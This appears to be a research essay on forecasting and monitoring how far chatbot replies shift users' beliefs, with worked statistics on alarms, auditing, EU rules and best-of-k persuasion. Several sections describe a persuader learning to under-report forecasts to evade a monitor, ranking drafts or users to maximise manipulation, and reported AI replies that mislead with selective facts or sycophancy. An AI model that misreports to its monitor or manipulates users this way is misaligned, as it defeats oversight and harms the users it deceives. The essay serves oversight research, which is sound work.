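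To apply the rule, the forecaster would have to know what citizens would conclude after deliberating, and for most topics nobody has held a poll. Old polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. The comparison works only for averages, since a poll can't show what a particular user would think after a weekend of discussion. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls. A chatbot might get the same result by worse means, or move people in a different direction because it has better information.

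### What the exceptions would require

Another way to answer the objection is to keep the budget but exempt some kinds of influence, most simply persuasion that the user has asked for. Someone who types "give me the best case for nuclear power" expects an argument, and a model can usually recognise such a request in the text. It is harder to decide how much the request permits. The user hasn't agreed to be given invented accident statistics, just as someone who asks which savings account to open hasn't agreed to a hidden advertisement. A chatbot with a hidden incentive could most easily influence users who ask for advice, so this exemption should cover only open persuasion.

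Exempting accurate information requires the model to know which of its claims are true. Current models can do this fairly well. The instruction to be accurate cut the share of false claims in GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories from 23% to 6%. But true claims can still mislead, and most of the claims in these arguments were accurate in every version. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, standard GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 11.5 points by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The model would therefore need to judge whether the whole reply misleads, as well as whether each claim is true.

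Much of the strongest persuasion would still count against the budget under the exemption. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), AI's most persuasive arguments tend to be its least accurate.

The most ambitious rule would cap only changes that the user wouldn't endorse. The model would then have to predict both the change and what the user would think of it. Asking users right after the conversation doesn't help much. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative than the honest chatbot's, and the misleading one also raised trust in AI more.

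Asking much later has a different problem, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he comes to believe them and wants to see more. He then endorses what he earlier rejected, and we can't determine from any amount of data about him which judgment should count.

Ashton and Franklin would ask for the user's consent beforehand. If a system could forecast how an item would change a user, it could describe the change and let the user decline, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. The forecast would have to be good enough to be worth showing, and showing it may change the item's effect. Ashton and Franklin also point out that a system could first change which preferences the user wants to have, and then get the user's consent without deception.

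A more practical test is whether the change survives a correction. In the conspiracy experiments, corrections reversed the effect of arguing for a theory but did not undo the effect of arguing against one. A budget could count only the part of a belief shift that would disappear once the user learned which claims were false. A company could measure this in a sample of conversations and train a forecaster on the results. The rule would miss arguments that mislead with true facts, because a fact-checker would find nothing to correct.

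## Using the forecast as a warning

A forecast too rough to enforce a cap might still tell a chatbot when to take a second look at what it is about to send. A warning doesn't need a running total in points. It only has to pick out the replies most likely to move someone a long way. This is self-monitoring, and as of December 2026 no known chatbot does it. It would work as follows:

1. The chatbot drafts a reply without sending it.
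2. It lists the beliefs the draft could change and forecasts the effect on each, compared with a neutral reply.
3. It compares the forecasts with a threshold.
4. If they are all below the threshold, it sends the draft. Otherwise it revises the draft, asks the user a question, or sends the draft and records the case for a person to review.

Suppose a user asks what to do with their savings, and a chatbot's draft reply recommends shares. The chatbot forecasts that the draft will raise the user's agreement with "Risky investments are usually worth it" by 16 points, which is above the threshold of 13. It could mention the chance of a loss in the draft and forecast again, or ask how soon the user will need the money. If the user had asked for the best case for shares, it would make more sense to send the draft and record it, because the user would want the argument.

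Step 2 is harder in ordinary conversation than in an experiment. Shen and colleagues told their forecasting models which statement the participant had rated. A chatbot has to guess which beliefs matter, and the advice on savings might also change what the user thinks of banks, debt or the chatbot itself. Checking more beliefs means flagging more conversations. If the chatbot checks five unrelated beliefs and flags 10% of the forecasts for each, it will flag 41% of conversations at least once.

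### Influence that nobody asked for

Chatbots also change people's views when no one has instructed them to persuade, so running the monitor only when there is such an instruction would be simpler but would miss some of these changes. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, randomly divided 616 people in the UK into four groups. Three groups talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes, while the control group recorded a short statement of their own views. Before and after, everyone rated feminism on a scale from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"). The table converts the effects to a 100-point scale.

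| GPT-4o's instructions | Average effect compared with control |
|---|---|
| Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | 9.6 points towards "not far enough" |
| Maintain that feminism has gone too far | 3.8 points towards "too far" |
| No stance | 3.7 points towards "not far enough" |

GPT-4o had no instructions to persuade anyone. When it had no stance to defend, it still moved people in one direction, about as far as it moved them in the other direction when it had one. The study covers one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. The result may also partly reflect how people feel they ought to answer questions about feminism.

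Monitoring the tone of the conversations would have done little to help detect changes in belief. A second model coded the transcripts and found sycophancy, such as praising the user or avoiding real disagreement, in 98% of the conversations without a stance. Sycophancy was not clearly linked to how much people's beliefs changed, although people rated sycophantic conversations as more persuasive.

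An alarm for large individual shifts would also miss an average effect of 3.7 points. A company would have to average its forecasts by topic to notice the effect, and could still miss it if the forecaster has the same political lean as the chatbot and classifies a one-sided answer as neutral.

A warning triggered by persuasive techniques would have the opposite problem, because it would appear on almost every reply. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five chatbots and users who asked for information or advice, based on Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. A language model checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques and found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of popular human comments on the same posts.

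This is less alarming than it sounds, because the list of techniques includes logical argument and encouragement, and most helpful answers contain one or the other. Logical argument appeared in 69% of the chatbots' replies, and encouragement appeared in 53% of those about mental health. The users were also simulated, and the researchers didn't measure belief change. When they told the chatbots to be persuasive, selective framing became more common, and invitations to reflect fell from about 21% of replies to 4%. A monitor could look for changes like these, but nobody has tested whether they accompany larger belief shifts. The PUPPET experiment showed that existing manipulation detectors mostly don't track belief shifts, so Shen and colleagues call for "belief impact auditing" instead.

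### How often the alarm would be right

The PUPPET results allow a rough estimate of how well an alarm based on forecasts would work. The estimate assumes that belief shifts follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 22 points, and that the forecasts correlate with them at 0.46, as GPT-4o's did. A large shift is a rise of more than 30 points, and the alarm flags the highest 10% of forecasts.

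1. A rise of 30 points is 30/22 = 1.36 standard deviations above the average. In a bell curve, 8.6% of cases lie beyond that point.
2. The highest 10% of forecasts are those at least 1.28 standard deviations above the average forecast.
3. When a forecast is *z* standard deviations above average, the expected shift is 0.46 × 22 × *z*, or 10.1*z* points. Actual shifts vary around this with a standard deviation of 22 × √(1 − 0.46²) = 19.5 points.
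4. At the bottom of the flagged group, where *z* is 1.28, the expected shift is 13 points and 19% of people rise by more than 30. Where *z* is 2.5, the expected shift is 25 points and 40% do.
5. Averaged over the whole flagged group, the figure is 27%.

In 10,000 conversations, the results would be:

| | Rise of more than 30 points | Smaller rise, no change or fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |
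| Not flagged | 593 | 8,407 | 9,000 |
| Total | 863 | 9,137 | 10,000 |

So 27% of the flags are right, about three times the 8.6% expected from flagging conversations at random. But the alarm catches only 270 of the 863 large shifts, or 31%.

Flagging more conversations catches more of them, at the cost of more false alarms:

| Share of conversations flagged | Flags that are right | Large shifts caught |
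|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 5% |
| 10% | 27% | 31% |
| 20% | 21% | 50% |
| 50% | 14% | 82% |

The threshold has to be much lower than the shifts it is meant to catch. If the forecasts are calibrated, flagging the top 10% means flagging every forecast above 13 points. A chatbot that flagged only forecasts of 30 points or more would flag about one conversation in 650 and catch only about 1% of the large shifts.

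Real belief shifts don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the true percentages could be somewhat different. In the PUPPET experiment, the average size of a shift, ignoring direction, was about 15.7 points, while a bell curve with the same standard deviation would give 17.6. Real shifts are therefore more concentrated near zero, with more extreme cases. The calculation also covers only rises, so the chatbot would need a second alarm for the lowest forecasts to catch large falls.

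A correct flag doesn't show that the chatbot caused the shift, either. If shifts follow the same bell curve around the averages from the PUPPET experiment, about 18% of people would increase their belief by more than 30 points after a conversation with a harmful incentive, but so would about 10% after a neutral one.

Forecasts made before a reply is sent would probably be less accurate than these figures. GPT-4o had the finished transcript and the user's first rating, and a chatbot normally has neither at that point. If the correlation fell to 0.3, 19% of the flags would be correct, and the flags would catch 22% of the large shifts. Better models could improve on this, but even at a correlation of 0.7, more than half of the flags would be false alarms. A chatbot could forecast again after the user answers, when it can no longer stop the reply but can still correct a misleading impression.

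Large shifts are probably also rarer in everyday use. If belief shifts there had a standard deviation of 10 points, only about 0.1% of conversations would produce a rise of more than 30 points. Even with a correlation of 0.46, fewer than one in a hundred flags would be correct.

The value of such an alarm depends on what the chatbot does when it goes off. If 27% of alarms are correct, there are 2.7 false alarms for every correct one, so the chatbot's response has to do at least 2.7 times as much good after a correct alarm as harm after a false one. Asking the user a short question could easily meet that standard, but refusing to continue probably wouldn't.

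The alarm may be more useful for comparing versions of a chatbot. Suppose the share of flagged conversations rises from 10% to 12% after an update, based on 10,000 conversations before it and 10,000 after. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The company would still need to check that its users hadn't started asking about different things.

### What to change after a warning

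If the chatbot revises the draft, it can change how certain the reply sounds and how much evidence it includes. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues tested both with 304 Americans in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025). Each person rated 24 statements, some factual and some matters of opinion, from 0 to 100, then rated each one again after reading an AI-written answer to it. The researchers prompted a language model to write six versions of every answer, with a detailed and a brief version in each of three tones. Detailed versions had at least two sources, two key facts and two statistics, while brief ones had one source, one fact and at most one statistic.

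| Tone | Average shift towards the AI's position |
|---|---|
| Hedged, with words such as "might" | 10.6 points |
| Neutral | 15.6 points |
| Assertive, with words such as "undoubtedly" | 13.2 points |

The neutral tone changed people's beliefs most, and the model wrote in that tone by default. Rewriting an assertive draft in a neutral tone could therefore make it more persuasive. Adding detail to a hedged answer increased the change in belief by 3.7 points, and there was no clear evidence that the effect of detail differed in the other tones.

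A chatbot could use these results to bring the forecast for almost any reply below a threshold of 13. If a draft has a forecast of 15, adding "might" and "possibly" could lower it to 10. The reply would be just as one-sided, and if its claims were well supported, it would now understate the evidence.

Weakening a reply can also do harm, because a chatbot that hedged after every warning would leave more people's mistakes uncorrected. In the factual task, the AI's answer was always correct, and people's accuracy rose from 63% to 80% after they read it. Across both tasks, people moved away from the AI's position in 23% of cases when it hedged, compared with 18% when it used a neutral tone.

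A warning should prompt the chatbot to check its draft, and the right revision depends on what is wrong with it. The chatbot should hedge if the draft sounds more certain than the evidence allows, and add any serious objection it leaves out. The experiment doesn't show how well adding objections would work, because all the extra detail in its replies supported the AI's position. If the draft is accurate and complete, the chatbot may have good reason to send it unchanged, however large the forecast change in belief.

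### A monitor inside or outside the chatbot

The persuader could make the forecasts itself, or a separate model could read each draft before the user does. No known study has compared how well the two work as warnings. Using the persuader takes less compute. If the separate model also gets the persuader's instructions and notes, the evidence on self-forecasts gives little reason to expect a large difference in accuracy. A separate model might notice a political lean that the persuader misses, but only if its own lean is different. Frantzi and colleagues cite research that found persistent biases across leading models.

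The main argument for a separate monitor is that the persuader may gain from low forecasts. Suppose a developer trains a shopping chatbot with a reward for every sale and makes it rewrite any draft with a forecast above 13 points. If a draft would move the user by 18 points on average, the chatbot can write a weaker one and lose some sales, or forecast 12 points and lose none. Training will favour the low forecast, even if the developer never intended this and the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

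Penalising inaccurate forecasts only weakly discourages this. If individual results vary around 18 with a standard deviation of 22, an honest forecast of 18 has an average squared error of 22² = 484. A forecast of 12 raises that to 484 + 6² = 520, only 7% more. No single conversation would expose the false forecast, but a randomised batch test like the one described earlier could, using drafts with a forecast of about 12. The test would need about 420 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point gap, by the same formula as in the earlier experiment with two persuaders.

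An unusual number of forecasts just below 13 wouldn't be enough to show that a chatbot is dishonest, because an honest one that rewrites each draft until it passes would produce the same pattern.

With a separate monitor, the persuader no longer makes the forecast, but it could still learn to write replies whose effect the monitor underestimates. If the monitor relies on the number of factual claims, for example, training might favour emotional personal stories. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor's forecasts out of the persuader's training and regularly checking them against users' ratings. But the developer may profit from low forecasts, in which case an outside organisation would need to do the checking.

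### What developers and the EU require

Developers' published rules mostly cover what a model is for and how it behaves, and don't limit how much it may change a user's beliefs. OpenAI describes its *Model Spec* (2025) as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The *Model Spec* states that the company won't allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". That rule doesn't clearly cover the feminism conversations in which GPT-4o had no assigned stance and still changed people's beliefs.

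In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. A warning fits that approach better than a fixed cap because the model still has to decide what to do. Anthropic has also published a large-scale analysis of "disempowering" interactions, which can leave people less able to form accurate beliefs or act on their own values. That analysis comes closer to measuring influence, but it doesn't forecast a reply's effect before the reply is sent. No known rule or published evaluation from either company requires a model to forecast how much a reply will change a user's beliefs.

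The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. Recital 29 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) describes techniques that impair people's free choice and may distort their behaviour "in a significantly harmful manner". The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) considers the requirements very strict, particularly the need to prove significant harm and a direct causal link to the system. A forecast of belief change proves neither, and although randomised comparisons like those in the voice study would be better evidence of a causal link, someone would still have to show that the change in belief led to harmful behaviour.

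The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more specific. Developers of the most capable models can follow it to help show that they comply with the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that these developers must always assess. For each one, they must define measurable levels of risk based on what the model can do, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and keep monitoring after release.

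The code therefore requires a kind of forecast of the harm a whole model might do. It doesn't require a forecast for each reply or an estimate of belief change in points, and a label such as "moderate" can be an acceptable estimate of risk.

Self-monitoring could still help a developer follow the code, which lists monitoring a model's outputs as a possible safety measure and also calls for information about the model's effects after release. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Commission's AI Office discussed with companies in July 2026 how data on real-world use could supplement pre-release tests. Average forecasts by topic would be useful data of this kind if the developer had checked them against ratings from a random sample of users.

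The code also requires developers to give independent evaluators access to their models, including a version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. These evaluators could check whether a chatbot gives lower forecasts for the same drafts when a low forecast lets it send them unchanged.

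## Using the forecast to choose the most persuasive reply

A chatbot that rewrites a draft because its forecast effect is too large could also rewrite it because the effect is too small. This suggests an argument against building good forecasters at all:

1. A forecast that ranks replies by their effect on a user is a score.
2. A developer can use a score to pick the most persuasive of several drafts (best-of-k selection) or as a reward in training.
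3. Therefore, whatever makes monitoring work better also makes persuasion stronger.

The premises are mostly right, and a large experiment shows that selecting replies by score can work on real people. But the conclusion is too broad, because some kinds of monitoring don't need to rank replies to the same person.

### What a persuader needs from a forecast

A chatbot can pick the most persuasive draft as long as its forecasts rank the drafts correctly. A forecaster could therefore be too poorly calibrated to enforce a cap on belief change and still be good at choosing persuasive replies.

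Choosing a reply during a conversation also requires a forecast made before the reply is sent, because the user sees only one of the drafts. An estimate made afterward can still be used to label old conversations as more or less persuasive. A company could then train a model to persuade using conversations in which users never rated their beliefs, which make up nearly all conversations.

Finally, the forecasts have to differ between drafts for the same user, unlike those in the earlier example of statistics and personal stories.

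### The gain from choosing among drafts

Suppose the drafts a chatbot might send to a user at some point in a conversation have true effects with a standard deviation of σ, and the forecasts have a correlation of ρ with those effects. If both follow bell curves, a draft whose forecast is *z* standard deviations above average has an expected effect ρσ*z* points above average. The chatbot writes *k* drafts and sends the one with the highest forecast, so the expected gain over sending a random draft is

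ρ × σ × E(k),

where E(k) is the average of the highest of *k* independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

For 12 drafts, E(k) is 1.63. With a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 3 points, the gain is 0.3 × 3 × 1.63, or about 1.5 points. The table keeps the standard deviation at 3 points and varies the correlation and the number of drafts.

| Drafts | E(k) | Gain at ρ = 0.1 | Gain at ρ = 0.3 | Gain at ρ = 0.6 |
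|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 5.8 |

Doubling the correlation between forecast and actual belief change doubles the gain, while writing more drafts soon adds little. A persuader therefore benefits more from a better forecaster than from a lot of extra computing.

Under the formula, a chatbot that instead sent the draft with the lowest forecast would reduce its average effect by the same 1.5 points. The dual-use argument's conclusion is therefore correct for a monitor that chooses among drafts, since any improvement in ρ helps equally with raising and lowering the effect.

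A forecaster could do other kinds of monitoring even if it predicted the same belief change for every draft reply to a given user. To find conversations for a person to review, it has to recognise which users are likely to be swayed. To notice that a chatbot pushes people one way on feminism, it has to get the average change for that topic right. Training a model to forecast belief change would probably improve all these abilities together, but they are distinct enough to test separately.

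### Choosing whom to persuade

A forecaster that can predict which people will change their beliefs most, but not which reply will change a given person's beliefs most, could still help a persuader choose targets. Suppose a campaign can talk to only a tenth of the people on its list, its chatbot's effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 with the actual effects. The tenth of people with the highest forecasts are on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean forecast, so talking to them instead of a random tenth adds 0.3 × 6 × 1.75, or about 3 points per conversation.

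That is twice the gain from choosing among 12 drafts in the worked example, mainly because I assumed that people differ more than replies do.

The real differences may be large too, as they seemed to be in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. A list of the users a chatbot should be most careful with would also show who is easiest to target.

### Why the winning forecast is too high

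The highest of several forecasts usually overestimates its draft's effect, because it tends to have a large positive error. Suppose the drafts' true effects average 8 points with a standard deviation of 3, and each forecast equals the true effect plus an independent random error that averages zero. If forecasts and true effects have a correlation of 0.3, the forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points. With normally distributed effects and errors, the highest of 12 forecasts will average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, or about 24 points, but the draft it belongs to will have an average effect of only about 9.5.

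A developer can correct this by multiplying each forecast's distance from the average by 0.09. This lowers the winning draft's forecast to about 9.5 without changing which draft wins. Without the correction, a company that used one forecaster both to select replies and to monitor them would believe its chatbot was more than twice as persuasive as it was. Monitoring with a second forecaster whose errors were unrelated to the first's would avoid this problem.

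The scorer's errors are harder to correct when the model is trained against the score, because the model learns to write more of whatever the scorer overrates, and a correction based on its old drafts may not fit the new ones. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) trained a model to write persuasive replies to academic reviewers and found that rewarding only format and quality scores led to repetitive, template-like answers. The researchers had to add a reward for differing from a set of generic replies.

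### Selecting replies in live conversations

Choosing messages by their predicted effect predates today's chatbots. In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate privately before they move. Cicero wrote candidate messages, predicted how players would act after each one, and at important moments discarded messages likely to leave it worse off. In 40 online games against people, it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once. But Cicero predicted moves in a game with fixed rules, and moves are much easier to check than changes in belief.

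*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested reply selection on political beliefs. Its three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and collected 76,977 responses from about 42,000 British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. These conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

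The researchers built their forecaster, called a reward model, in three steps:

1. They took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each one off after every turn, so that a single conversation provided several training examples.
2. They trained GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how much the whole conversation would persuade the participant. To keep it from fitting the data too closely, they also had it predict the participant's next message, ratings of the conversation, and whether the participant had given the latest reply a thumbs up.
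3. In the later experiments, the persuader wrote 12 or 20 drafts at every turn. The reward model scored them all, and the software sent the winner.

The table gives average effects in points out of 100, compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Drafts | Without selection | With selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
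| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

Selection made the smallest Llama model 51% more persuasive, which brought it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The commercial models gained an average of only 0.63 points, or about 6%. They showed no measurable gain with 12 drafts and a gain of 0.80 points with 20. Much of that difference may be chance, because going from 12 drafts to 20 should raise the gain by only about 15%.

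If the gains from seven replies add up, the formula implies that ρσ was about 0.27 points per reply for the small Llama model and 0.06 for the commercial models in the last experiment. The commercial models' drafts may have been too similar for selection to make much difference, as the researchers suggest. It is less likely that the drafts were too different from the reward model's training data, because much of that data came from conversations with GPT-4o, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o still gained very little from selection.

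The drafts could easily have been more varied, because each conversation used one of eight persuasion strategies and the reward model chose only among drafts written with that strategy. In the last experiment, the strongest and weakest strategies differed by more than 6 points in average effect, so a persuader that could switch between strategies might gain more.

The researchers also tried training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations, after adjusting for participants' starting views and backgrounds. The gain of 0.26 points could have been due to chance. One possible reason for the lack of a clear gain is that many of these conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, and copying the chatbot's replies doesn't reproduce that. The reward model learned from equally noisy outcomes, but it could compare successful conversations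 with unsuccessful ones.

### Prompts, accuracy and persistence

Telling models to focus on facts and evidence worked about as well as the reward model did on the Llama models. The average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, which means asking about the participant's views before arguing, did worse than that basic instruction. Personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average.

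More persuasive settings often produced less accurate claims. Selection reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points for the Llama models and had no detectable effect for the commercial ones. The instruction to use facts reduced accuracy much more. With that instruction, 62% of claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other instructions.

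False claims don't seem to have made the replies more persuasive. Telling the largest Llama model to make things up lowered its accuracy without making it more persuasive. The inaccuracies may instead be a side effect of packing in more claims. A forecaster used to choose replies could therefore give high scores to long lists of claims whether or not they are true. A prompt in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explicitly asks a model to pick the most convincing candidate message regardless of whether it is true.

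To estimate the combined effect of all these methods, the researchers used a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, training, prompt and personal information would work best. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions had a measured average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations, and the effect reached 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. Each prediction came from data that excluded the conversation itself, so these results avoid the inflated forecast described above. About 30% of the claims in these 500 conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

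A conversation also gives a persuader more chances to choose what to say than a single message does. Without any such selection, a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more.

A month later, however, GPT-4o's conversations had an effect of 3.2 points and its messages 3.0, so most of the conversations' advantage had probably disappeared. This follow-up covered only the first experiment, before the reward model existed, so it can't show whether the gains from selection last.

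### Training a persuader

Best-of-k selection leaves the persuader unchanged. Training it on the same scores could teach it to write a high-scoring reply in one draft. The most direct example is the method of Liu and colleagues, in which simulated users answer hidden yes-or-no questions after every turn, and the change in their answers becomes the persuader's reward for that turn. This trains the model to produce large belief shifts, using a signal that could also warn a developer about them.

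Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also trained a model to persuade a simulated listener, rewarding it for moving the listener towards a chosen position. Even a model with 3 billion parameters improved, and the improvement carried over to other listener models. The 45 people in the study only judged whether the simulated listeners' reactions in the transcripts were plausible.

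Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, taught models to choose among 11 strategies, such as appealing to authority or repeating a claim. The task was to make another model accept a false statement, for example that a writer had worked in Paris instead of Munich. They trained the models on pairs of successful and failed attempts, and 3,000 examples were enough to improve the success rate with most strategies.

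None of these three studies shows that the trained models became better at persuading people. A bare assertion can persuade simulated users more than GPT-5's arguments do, so training may teach a model to exploit weaknesses in simulated users that people don't have.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. They started with a Llama model that they had trained on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it refusing requests. Training it to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. They then trained it further on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had raised readers' ratings more than the other. This added 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

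The pairs came from the same data as the arguments in the previous step, so they may have contained little new information. Some arguments may also have won because their readers were easier to persuade. The researchers didn't preregister the study. GPT-4's texts had no more effect than neutral ones, which is surprising given the other experiments. Still, the result shows that training a model to prefer persuasive replies doesn't necessarily make it more persuasive.

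### Reasons the danger may be smaller

For current commercial models, the measured gain from selection is small. A user wouldn't notice an extra 0.63 points, and other influences on their beliefs would be much larger. A company or campaign can still benefit from a small average gain over millions of conversations. The measured gains may understate what is possible, since the reward model was a version of GPT-4o and chose among similar drafts. But a better forecaster can't help much if every draft has nearly the same effect.

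The effect should be even weaker in ordinary use. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* questions whether many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political conversations outside a paid study. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved beliefs by only about 1 point, so even a 51% improvement would add half a point. Both points are less reassuring for conversations that users start themselves, such as asking which candidate to vote for or which savings account to open.

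Persuaders can also make a model more persuasive without forecasting belief change. They can instruct it to use facts at no extra cost, and a shop can train its chatbot directly on sales. OpenAI's changes between two versions of GPT-4o had no known aim of making it more persuasive, but they increased its effect by 3.5 points, more than selection added to any model. Refusing to build forecasters would therefore leave many other ways to make models more persuasive.

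Forecasts matter most when the persuader can't observe the outcome. A company can easily count its sales, but few users report that a chatbot has changed their view of immigration. A forecaster trained on a large experiment could estimate how much each of millions of such conversations changed the user's view. It could also rank messages that other people wrote, as GPT-4 did with anti-vaccine posts in the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues.

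### Keeping a monitor from becoming a persuader

The simplest rule is to keep forecasts out of training. This rules out methods like that of Liu and colleagues, but it allows best-of-k selection, which requires no change to the chatbot. Forecasts could still affect training indirectly if a company sends the drafts with the highest forecasts and later trains the model on its chat logs, even if the logs contain no scores.

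Another option is to use a separate forecaster that is rewarded for predicting a listener's belief accurately, not for changing it. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trained a model this way. The correct answers came from mathematical models of how people respond to evidence, so the forecaster's accuracy on real users has yet to be shown. Rewarding accuracy removes the incentive to persuade during training, but anyone who can submit several drafts to the finished forecaster can still use it to rank them by persuasiveness.

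The number of drafts the forecaster will score therefore matters as much as how the developer trained it. If it scores only one draft per turn, the chatbot can't use the scores to choose between drafts. If the chatbot may submit a second draft, the gain in the worked case is at most about 0.5 points instead of 1.5. Capping the number of drafts would also limit how far a chatbot could reduce its influence by rewriting its replies. A determined company could get around the cap by saving the scores from many conversations and training its own copy of the forecaster on them.

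Hiding the exact forecasts only partly prevents a persuader from using them to choose its reply. Suppose the monitor only flags drafts whose forecasts are in the highest tenth for that user. A persuader that writes 12 drafts will have at least one flagged draft 72% of the time. If it sends a flagged draft whenever it has one and a random draft otherwise, it keeps about 74% of the gain it would get from seeing every forecast. Flagging only the highest 1% reduces this to about 17%, but the monitor would then miss most of the replies it should catch.

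Average forecasts are safer because a monthly report on how a chatbot is changing beliefs about each topic doesn't show which draft would most persuade a particular user. Forecasts are also most reliable as averages. A company could still compare reports for different versions of its chatbot and keep the most persuasive one, but it could do the same with ordinary experiments.

Outside auditors with access to the chatbot could test for selection directly. For a sample of real conversations, they could generate new drafts, forecast how persuasive each draft and the sent reply would be, and compare the scores. If the company sends the draft with the highest forecast out of 12, and the auditors' forecasts correlate at 0.5 with the company's, the sent replies will score about 0.8 standard deviations above the average draft. Around a dozen independent conversations would give the auditors an 80%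 chance of detecting this difference.

A high score wouldn't prove that the company was selecting for persuasion, because choosing the clearest or most helpful draft could have a similar effect. The auditors would also need to see the selection software. They would find nothing unusual if training had already made every draft more persuasive. They could detect that only by comparing the chatbot with an earlier version on real people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* needed nearly 18,000 conversations to measure a gain of 0.80 points with a standard error of 0.24.

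Audits and access limits work only where someone can enforce them. OpenAI could have refused to train the reward model in these experiments because the researchers used its fine-tuning service. It has no such control over models with public weights. The persuader that gained most from selection was one of these models, and it was small enough to run on a laptop.
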